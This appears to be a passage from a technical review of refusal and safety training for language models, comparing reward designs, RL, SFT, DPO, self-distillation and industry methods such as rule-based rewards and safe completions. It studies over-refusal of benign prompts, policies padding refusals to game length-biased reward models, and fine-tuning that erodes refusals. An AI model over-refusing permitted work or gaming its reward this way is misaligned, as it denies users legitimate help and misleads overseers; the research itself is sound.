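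Zhang and colleagues' results give less support for training on explanations. On XSTest, their model trained on explanations refused 9.6% of safe prompts, compared with 9.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals. However, their models had less over-refusal to remove. Ordinary requests made up nine tenths of the training set, and both models refused only about 76% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Their judge was also less strict than the one in *Refuse without Refusal*, since it only classified each response as a refusal or an attempt to comply.

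The explanations did make safety more durable. Zhang and colleagues continued training both models on 7,473 grade-school maths problems and then tested them on AdvBench again. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on explanations. The researchers argue that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little connection to the request. In a separate test, the gradient for a fixed refusal was about eight times as large as for an explanation written for the request, but only slightly larger than for an arbitrary fixed sentence. The gradient for an explanation that was the same for every request fell between those for the fixed refusal and the request-specific explanation. The researchers acknowledge that these experiments don't fully separate the effects of length and content.

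Explanations could also leak harmful details. In this experiment, GPT-4o graded the answers from the model trained on explanations. It classified 352 of them as refusals and found no specific, usable harmful content in any of those. However, it may have classified an answer that leaked details as a non-refusal.

### When the helpfulness judge prefers long answers

Scoring refusals or benign answers with a general reward model may instead push the policy toward longer responses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, note that the longer answer wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data exaggerate the preference. A policy trained with such a model could get a higher reward by padding its refusals.

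Removing a reward model's length bias can make it worse at recognising needless refusals. In one study, researchers tested a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on RM-Bench, which presents answers in short, detailed and richly formatted versions. A pair of answers is easy when the better one is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard when the worse one is. The researchers estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on easy and hard pairs, reweighted the training pairs to lower performance on easy pairs and raise it on hard ones, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones, while the overall average hardly changed.

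That average obscured a collapse on safety prompts that a model should answer. The researchers traced the collapse largely to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. A likely explanation is that the better response to these prompts is a full answer and the worse one is a short refusal. Length then correlates with quality, so correcting for length can reduce the weight of the examples that teach a reward model to penalize needless refusals. A policy trained with this reward model would lose less reward for refusing benign prompts.

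The researchers used this diagnosis to set a separate target for each subject area, treating safety prompts that a model should answer and those it should refuse as two areas. Accuracy on hard pairs then rose by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for the simpler correction, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. But accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler correction. A developer who corrects a reward model for length should at least check that it still scores answers above refusals on borderline prompts.

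### Rewarding content instead of length

Giving blank and irrelevant replies no reward is a more direct way to stop them. In the wallet example, this would set the first two replies to 0 and leave the three refusals at 1. Blank replies are easy to detect, and a judge can check whether a reply addresses the request. This removes the most obvious loophole without a minimum length, so a brief refusal to a plainly harmful request still earns the full reward. But the bare apology, the padded apology and the explanation still earn the same reward as each other.

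Scoring the usefulness of a refusal can break that tie. Suppose a judge gave the explanation 0.5 for usefulness, both apologies 0.1 and the other two replies 0. Adding these scores to the safety scores would give the explanation an advantage of +1.94 and each apology −0.22. Unlike the floor and the band, this method treats the two 150-token replies differently. But it also brings back the risk of rewarding partial leaks, and a judge that prefers long answers may reward padding.

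Zhang and colleagues used a usefulness score to choose training pairs for DPO. They sampled 50 answers per prompt and gave each a helpfulness score $r$ and a cost $c$, where a negative cost means safe. Among the safe answers, they preferred the one with the lowest $r \times c$. For example, a bare refusal with $r$ = 0.5 and $c$ = −5 gets −2.5, while a refusal that offers alternatives might have $r$ = 2 and $c$ = −4, which gives −8, so it would be preferred. If none of the 50 answers was unsafe, an unhelpful one could become the rejected answer in the pair, so the method can train directly against terse refusals.

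Compared with the dataset's original pairs, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna and from 66.3% to 58.1% for Alpaca, two early open models. The gain may come less from the usefulness score than from sampling answers from the model itself. In a further comparison on Alpaca, the rate was 11.9% when a random safe answer was preferred and 13.3% with the usefulness rule, and after more training on ordinary requests both rates were about 61%. The usefulness rule's rate for Alpaca was 58.1% in the main experiment but 13.3% here, so the two experiments must differ in some other way. The main reason to score usefulness is to make refusals more useful to readers, but the researchers did not measure whether this happened.

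Mixing in benign prompts lowers the total reward for a policy that refuses everything, but it does not change the rewards for the five replies to the wallet question, so any effect on how the policy words its refusals has to carry over from other prompts. In TARS, a general preference score on harmful prompts, which can favour explanations over apologies, did not clearly improve the trade-off. Developers who mainly want to reduce over-refusal therefore have better evidence for adding borderline prompts than for lengthening refusals. A usefulness score makes more sense when refusals need to be informative, for instance when people in distress ask for dangerous information and should be told where to find help.

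## Reinforcement learning compared with other training methods

Reinforcement learning takes more computation than imitation because the model has to write every rollout and a judge has to score it. To justify the extra computation, it should give a better trade-off between resisting attacks and over-refusing, but the evidence that it does is thin. Reinforcement learning often performs slightly better than imitation when both use the same prompts, but few researchers have given both methods the same amount of computation, and several did not measure over-refusal.

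The main alternative to imitation is DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, such as a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen reference model, and needs no new rollouts.

The comparisons in earlier sections give mixed results. Reinforcement learning beat both SFT and DPO in the TARS experiments, though the SFT baseline may have been poorly tuned. In the Beacon experiments, ThinkSafe, which trains by imitation, beat GRPO on the Qwen3 models but lost to it on the DeepSeek models.

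### The same safety prompts, with examples or with a reward

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models on the prompts of STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated STAR-1's answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and learned from the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference model. The reinforcement learning algorithm was REINFORCE++, which resembles PPO but has no value model. The researchers also fine-tuned models on two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, and used R2D-R1 for CPO, a preference method.

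The table gives two safety scores, where higher is safer, and the average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ / AIR-Bench | DeepSeek 7B, reasoning (%) | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ / AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.73 / 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.75 / 0.43 | 59.9 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 64.7 |
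| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.78 / 0.51 | 68.1 |
| CPO, R2D-R1 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 52.0 | 0.79 / 0.55 | 64.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 / 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.81 / 0.58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning had the best safety scores on both models, but they were only slightly better than those of SFT on the same prompts. The dataset mattered more than the method. On Qwen3-8B, switching the SFT data from R2D-R1 to STAR-1 raised average reasoning accuracy by 8.2 points, while switching from SFT to reinforcement learning on STAR-1 raised it by 0.4 points. The researchers conclude that SFT often damages reasoning, but SFT on STAR-1 left average accuracy unchanged on one model and slightly improved it on the other.

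We can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning improved the trade-off, because none of the tests measures over-refusal. The AIR-Bench score is the share of risky prompts that the model refused, as judged by GPT-4o, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The researchers matched the prompts across training methods but not the amount of computation.

The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it doesn't need example answers suited to the model. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 on the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 on Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture. Jia and colleagues suggest that answers from DeepSeek-R1 are a poor match for Granite, though Granite also started with a higher score and had less room to improve. Reinforcement learning made Granite safer than SFT did in most categories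 of harm.

They also argue that the difference in reasoning arises because SFT leaves the model less able to explore. On competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, SFT lowered the entropy of the next token from 3.12 to 2.73 at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model may change direction, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.00. But the SFT model was slightly more accurate than the original model on these problems, so the lower entropy did no visible harm there.

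### GRPO and evolution strategies

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which randomly change a model's weights and keep the changes in proportion to the reward they bring. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, for 300 iterations with each method.

In each iteration, the researchers made 30 copies of the model and added different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each. Every copy answered ten prompts. They standardised the copies' average rewards to get a score $z_i$ for each, and then updated the weights:

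$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i\,\epsilon_i-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

The last term pulls the weights back towards the original model $\theta_0$. With $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\lambda = 10$, it removes 0.5% of the distance from $\theta_0$ at each step. Because the method compares whole models instead of answers to one prompt, it can still learn from a prompt to which one copy would give eight equally unsafe answers.

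Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reward for all the runs. On harmful prompts, the safety of the answer counted for three quarters of the reward and the safety of the visible reasoning for one quarter. On benign prompts, the reward was the helpfulness of the answer. The researchers also instructed the model being trained to refuse harmful requests and help with safe ones, but removed this instruction for the test.

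| | Harmful responses (%) | MATH-200 accuracy (%) | Average tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 93.0 | – |
| Evolution strategies, no pull | 13.8 | 91.5 | 604 |
| Evolution strategies with pull | 9.9 | 92.5 | 664 |
| GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 | 745 |

The harm rates come from eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts. Only evolution strategies with the pull clearly reduced the harm rate, by 5.5 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6). GRPO had almost no effect on safety and lowered mathematics accuracy by five points. It also produced the longest rollouts on average, though its token-level loss would not have favoured short refusals anyway.

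This comparison is weak evidence against GRPO because the training sets were very different: evolution strategies used 15 harmful and 15 benign prompts, while GRPO used 800 harmful and 200 benign ones. The researchers had first tried GRPO with smaller sets of 30 to 800 prompts, which gave harm rates of 16.6% to 23.7%, all above the original model's. They suspect that the instruction to refuse made all eight answers to many prompts equally safe, which would leave GRPO with no training signal from those prompts, but they did not report how often this happened.

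The choice of checkpoint was also based on little data. The researchers measured the reward every 50 iterations on 40 validation prompts, so one answer going from the best score to the worst would move the average by 0.025. Validation reward fell after iteration 150 in the GRPO run and in both evolution-strategy runs, so the decline isn't specific to GRPO. The researchers tested the iteration-150 checkpoint from all three runs.

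Latif and colleagues trained only one model per method, and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the final test. They had no usable test of over-refusal because some of their benign test prompts were also training prompts, so the better-scoring model may just refuse more often.

### DPO on models that use tools

In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) studied harmful requests to models that can read and change files through the model context protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The requests sound casual and contain none of the alarming words that often trigger refusals. Halloran used DPO to train eight models on 1,035 of these requests and 1,035 benign ones, with a fixed refusal as the preferred answer to each harmful request.

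Halloran reports that models "based on GRPO" were poor at learning to refuse. Their strict refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refused in all ten attempts, rose by an average of 45% relative to its starting value, compared with 87% across all the models. Halloran had used GRPO to train two of these models on grade-school mathematics, and the other two were DeepSeek models that had learned by imitating a larger model trained with GRPO. All four then learned to refuse through DPO, so the results do not compare GRPO and DPO as refusal methods.

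The baselines weren't matched. The two DeepSeek models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, had no counterparts that differed only in their earlier training. The two models that Halloran trained with GRPO did, but the averages combine all four. Relative gains also exaggerate small changes, since going from 1% to 2% counts as a 100% improvement. The absolute averages are also puzzling because they fell from 8.5% before DPO to 6.7% after it, although Halloran reports improvement for most models.

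With DPO alone, the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, strictly refused only 34% of the harmful requests. Without DPO, the same model refused 73.4% when Halloran retrieved similar training examples and added them to the prompt, and combining the two methods raised this to 79.8%. The training data therefore contained enough information for a much higher refusal rate than DPO achieved. All the models still accepted nearly all of the benign requests, though these were ordinary uses of the tools and probably easy to recognise as harmless.

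### The safety tax and self-distillation

Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that first learned to reason and then received safety training. Learning to reason made the models less safe. Safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning, a loss the researchers named the safety tax. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues tried two safety datasets, and the one that made the model safer also reduced its ability more.

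*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. By this definition, using the average accuracy in Jia and colleagues' experiments, the tax on Qwen3-8B was 7.8 points after SFT on R2D-R1 and zero after SFT on STAR-1. Safety training therefore does not always reduce reasoning performance, even when it relies on imitation.

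One common explanation is that the example answers come from another model, so imitating them changes how the trained model reasons. ThinkSafe avoids this by having the model write its own examples. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that even with self-written examples, SFT doesn't correct what the model currently writes, because the examples stay fixed while the model changes. SFT also gives every token of an example equal weight, although the decision to refuse depends mostly on the first few.

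Their method, OPSA, trains on the model's current rollouts but uses no reward. For each prompt, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer $y$. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the same prompt $q$ and answer, preceded by an instruction $c$. On harmful prompts the instruction encourages refusal, and on benign prompts it encourages help. Training then brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's by reducing

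$$L=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,q,y_{<t})\ \|\ p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. (In practice, they averaged this with the KL divergence in the other direction.)

Suppose the teacher starts its answer with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, while the student does so 10% and 90% of the time. The divergence at this token is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36, so training strongly favours "Sorry" even if all of the student's rollouts begin with "Sure". If those rollouts were all equally unsafe, GRPO would provide no training signal. Where the teacher and student agree, the divergence is zero and the weights hardly change, which should protect the model's other abilities. On 500 harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues found that the divergence was largest in the first ten tokens and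 faded after about thirty.

The method depends on an instruction that makes the teacher safer. The researchers wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher success rates led to less harm after training, without more over-refusal. Three instructions would fall in this order by chance one time in six for each model, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

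The OPSA paper compares its method with SafeChain and ThinkSafe on five reasoning models, using the same prompt source, learning rate and number of passes. It reports a better balance of safety and reasoning for OPSA, with the largest gains on small models, at 8.85 points on a 1.5B DeepSeek model and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. However, OPSA needs extra computation to generate rollouts during training. A follow-up, *EOPSA* (2026), reports better results from training on only about 2% of tokens than from training on all of them.

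Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own current answers and uses a reward. OPSA does only the first and still seems to improve on SFT, so part of the benefit that researchers credit to reinforcement learning may not come from the reward. The main comparison had no GRPO baseline, so it doesn't show whether adding a reward would help further.

### Whether later training on mathematics or code erodes refusals

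Developers often continue training a model after it has learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described in the previous section, refusals also fell sharply after further training on grade-school mathematics.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon study, Cho, Song and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids this tradeoff. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Across six pairs of models compared before and after such training, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while it rose by 24.75 points for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

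The average hides a split between models. The table pools the paper's results on its five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 prompts in all.

| Original model | Later training | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5 → 15.2 |
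| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5 → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8 → 44.1 |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most harmful prompts and so had few refusals to lose. All three runs that started from the Instruct models, which were the safest, ended with more harmful answers. On the largest prompt set, the 32B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about one point, so the increase is too large to be noise from the choice of prompts.

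SFT still weakened refusals far more than GRPO, but it also changed the models far more. Both SFT models learned from examples of worked reasoning, and their AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%. The 32B model trained with GRPO learned from much easier problems and reached only 16.7%, one more problem out of 30 than before training. A fair test would compare the methods' loss of refusals at the same gain in mathematics.

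Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ ideally multiplies the probability of each way of answering by $w = e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is its chance of success, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If $s$ is the chance that an answer is safe, the change in safety is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both terms calculated under the original model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

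This argument treats each prompt separately. A harmful prompt has no mathematical answer to check, so $g$ is the same for every response and the formula predicts no change. But a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, and the objective doesn't determine how the model responds to harmful ones because it covers only mathematics prompts. Erosion would most likely come through the shared parameters, which the theorem leaves out.

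Latif and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, suggest that the effect on safety depends on the reward. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench. After reinforcement learning applied directly to that model, the rate was 35.1% with a reward for mathematics, 25.7% for code, 10.3% for following instructions and 55.7% for general tasks. On a second benchmark, the mathematics version was less safe than the base model. Like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model had little refusal training to lose, so these results are better evidence of whether such rewards add safety than of whether they erode it.

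### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should use the same training prompts, with the same proportions of harmful, benign and borderline requests. If one method also needs example answers, their source matters, as the results with STAR-1 and R2D-R1 illustrate. The same judge should score the models from every method in the final test, and it should not be a judge that supplied a reward or filtered examples during training.

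Training methods can use different amounts of computation even with the same number of prompts or rollouts. Latif and colleagues generated 90,000 rollouts with each version of evolution strategies and 19,200 with GRPO, yet GRPO needed about 20 to 30% more arithmetic because it also calculated gradients and ran a reference model. A fair comparison would count that extra computation, the judge's computation and the search for a good learning rate for each method.

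Each method also needs several training runs, because confidence intervals based on test prompts don't cover the differences between runs. Even testing the same model twice can give different results. Latif and colleagues tested the GRPO model twice with matching recorded settings and found it 3.0 points less safe than the original in one test and 5.5 points safer in the other. If the standard deviation between training runs is two points, researchers need about 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between methods, but only about three for a five-point difference. They should also train each method at several levels of caution and measure over-refusal at each, so that they compare trade-off curves instead of single models.

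## What developers report from training large models

Most of the experiments so far trained models with at most 14 billion parameters. Companies that train much larger models publish few controlled comparisons, but some describe their rewards and prompt mixes, and a few report what changed at each stage of training. In their accounts from 2024 to 2026, the companies differ most in which responses to harmful prompts they reward.

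### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI developed the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) because human preference data on safety had proved hard to get right. For example, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those with a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

After the first PPO run on the human data, the model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. The annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts had a poorly rated refusal among the four. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The prompts were evenly split between ones to answer and ones to refuse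 outright, but that was evidently not enough when the answers to them were unbalanced. The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the worse answers to each safe prompt with a refusal, and they used the corrected data for the baseline in their comparisons.

Their own method doesn't teach a reward model about safety through examples. It breaks the policy down into propositions, which are short statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as that it contains an apology, criticises the user, or includes disallowed content. A grader model reads the prompt and the answer and gives the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

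$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are mostly the grader's probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one for each prompt. They then minimised the average of

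$$\max\big(0,\ 1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_{\text{worse}})-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_{\text{better}})\big)$$

over pairs of these answers. This loss is zero only if the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a brief refusal 0.5. The rules then have to add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the harmful answer. With about 20 weights per type of prompt, the fit takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

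For the comparison, Mu and colleagues used PPO to train a model similar in size to GPT-4, with equal numbers of prompts it should refuse outright and prompts it should answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers without unsafe content and the share of safe prompts the model answered.

| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation (%) | Over-refusal, human evaluation (%) | F1 | Unsafe answers, WildChat (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
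|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 95.8 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
| Human safety data | 0.0 | 15.3 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7 | 3.0 | 97.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The model trained with rules had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human data (97.1 against 91.7), but a helpfulness-only model, trained without any safety data, already scored 95.8. The human evaluation had 283 prompts to answer and only 70 to refuse, and the share of unsafe answers seems to be calculated over all 353. If all the unsafe answers were to harmful prompts, the model trained with rules answered about 14% of those prompts unsafely and the helpfulness-only model about 32%. On 790 harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the model trained with rules gave unsafe answers far more often than the one trained on human data. Llama Guard 2, a classifier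 not used in the training, also flagged more of its answers as unsafe, at 4.8% against 1.2%. The rules thus removed most of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe, which a developer might accept for some topics and reject for others.

The tests on a medium-sized model are more informative about reinforcement learning. The figures here follow the main text because the appendix seems to swap two column headings. With human data, PPO lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 9.1% to 0.7% but raised over-refusal from 11.3% to 24.7%. With the rules, PPO lowered unsafe answers from 10.3% to 5.5% and over-refusal from 10.0% to 6.3%. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human data cut over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3% but raised unsafe answers from 0.7% to 3.8%. The supervised stage also contributed, since the model trained with rules over-refused 11.2% of safe prompts, rather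 than 6.3%, when it had no ideal answers to imitate before PPO.

A weak grader also caused over-refusal. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on prompts the model should answer, and in 5% on prompts it should refuse outright. With the largest grader, both error rates were below 2%. With larger graders, the trained model over-refused less and its safety stayed about the same. Recognising an apology is easier than recognising a complete answer, so a developer who uses a cheaper grader is likely to get more needless refusals.

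The researchers also found that a higher ratio of harmful to safe prompts made the model safer but more prone to over-refuse, much as in the TARS sweep. Increasing the number of safety prompts without changing the ratio had a milder effect, raising safety and slightly raising over-refusal, with the largest improvement in the style of refusals. Prompts about self-harm, where the policy called for an empathetic reply, were initially about a quarter as common as prompts the model was supposed to answer. Raising them to about the same number improved the style of these replies without hurting the other measures.

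### From policies to safe completions

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which it used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two stages and changes the second. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the written safety policy for that kind of request, reasons about the policy and answers. A judge that has the policy discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then imitates the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the policy's content. In the original second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

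Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, object that this reward makes the model's response depend entirely on how it reads the user's intent. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second, although both answers would have been equally useful to an attacker.

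Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, instead scores what the answer contains. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, answer $i$ earns

$$r_i=h_i\,s_i$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for an answer that complies fully with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's legitimate interests in another way, for instance through safe alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal.

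This second route to a high score fixes a weakness of simply multiplying the two scores, which gives a refusal with no helpfulness credit as low a reward as a dangerous answer. How well it works depends on how much helpfulness credit the refusal gets. In the earlier example, the partial leak earned 0.63 under the product, so a perfectly safe refusal needs a helpfulness score above 0.63 to beat it. If the safety judge scored the leak as more severe, giving it 0.4 instead of 0.7, the leak would earn 0.36 and the refusal would only need a helpfulness score above that. The two judges therefore have to be calibrated against each other as well as individually accurate.

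OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to suit the new reward. The old policy was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The automated evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers sampled for each. In the first comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Among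 safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts follows largely from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. It confirms that the models learned the new style of refusal, but says little about whether people benefit from it. Human reviewers provide better evidence. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

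| | Controlled pair, refusal training | Controlled pair, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe (%) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Judged the more helpful answer (%) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

The remaining cases in the second row were ties. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they also preferred the models trained for safe completions.

Yuan and colleagues report that the unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Such shares can mislead on their own. If one model gives ten unsafe answers, four of them severe, and another gives the same ten plus four minor violations, the second model has a lower severe share (29% rather than 40%) but is no safer. Safe-completion training could well add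 minor violations, because it encourages the model to answer in part where it used to refuse. In the controlled pair, safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour did fall slightly. Human ratings still suggest a real improvement, since the proportion of all answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

The controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the two versions were also trained on different answers in the supervised stage. Some or all of the gain could come from those answers.

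### Answers within limits, or clear refusals

The strongest argument for judging the answer rather than the user's apparent intent is that a model can't verify who is asking. If an attacker rewrites a suspicious request as a chemistry exercise, a model that relies on apparent intent will supply the harmful details. A limit on those details applies to both wordings. It also lets a student or security worker get a general explanation instead of a refusal.

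Clear refusals still have advantages. If the model provides no detail, nobody needs to decide how much is dangerous, whereas the safe-completion reward depends on how well the judge recognizes dangerous detail. The judge scores one prompt and answer at a time, so it could also miss a user who combines several permissible overviews. Bare refusals are also easier to audit. OpenAI kept outright refusals for one case, when the user clearly states an intention to do harm. The policy then tells the model to decline politely, even if the requested information is general enough that it would otherwise be allowed. Under safe-completion training, however, innocent wording no longer guarantees a full answer.

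OpenAI's two methods also differ in the kind of refusal they reward. Mu and colleagues' rules defined the ideal refusal of a request for criminal advice as a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added. A year later, Yuan and colleagues rewarded refusals for including more than that.

### A judge with a middle category

Either approach needs a judge, and most developers keep theirs private, but the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team reports that using the classifier as a reward made a model considerably safer while preserving its helpfulness. Wang, Wang and colleagues also used these classifiers for their models that look up safety rules.

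Qwen3Guard labels an answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately labels whether it is a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a hybrid reward can use the refusal label to penalize refusals of benign prompts and add a helpfulness score for the other answers.

Developers can make the reward stricter or looser by counting the middle category, controversial content, as unsafe or safe. Neither choice suits every purpose. On prompts from Aegis, a public dataset, the 8B classifier had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

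The classifier's training mix also affects its strictness. When the researchers raised the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1, the classifier started to label as safe some borderline prompts that it had previously labelled unsafe. A developer who trains a judge therefore has to balance the training data for both the judge and the policy, and an error in the judge's mix affects the policy through the reward.

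### Beam: pass or fail, with context

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, gives the fullest recent account of refusal training. Beam is an open model that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Reflection trained two experts from the same base model, one for reasoning and computer tasks and the other, the alignment teacher, for conversation and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate both.

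The alignment teacher first went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 1.6% of which concerned safety. Reflection collected the prompts in rounds, each time searching for harmful requests that the current model complied with and requests that it refused needlessly. The answers came from a model that was given the safety policy, much as in deliberative alignment. A second model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy.

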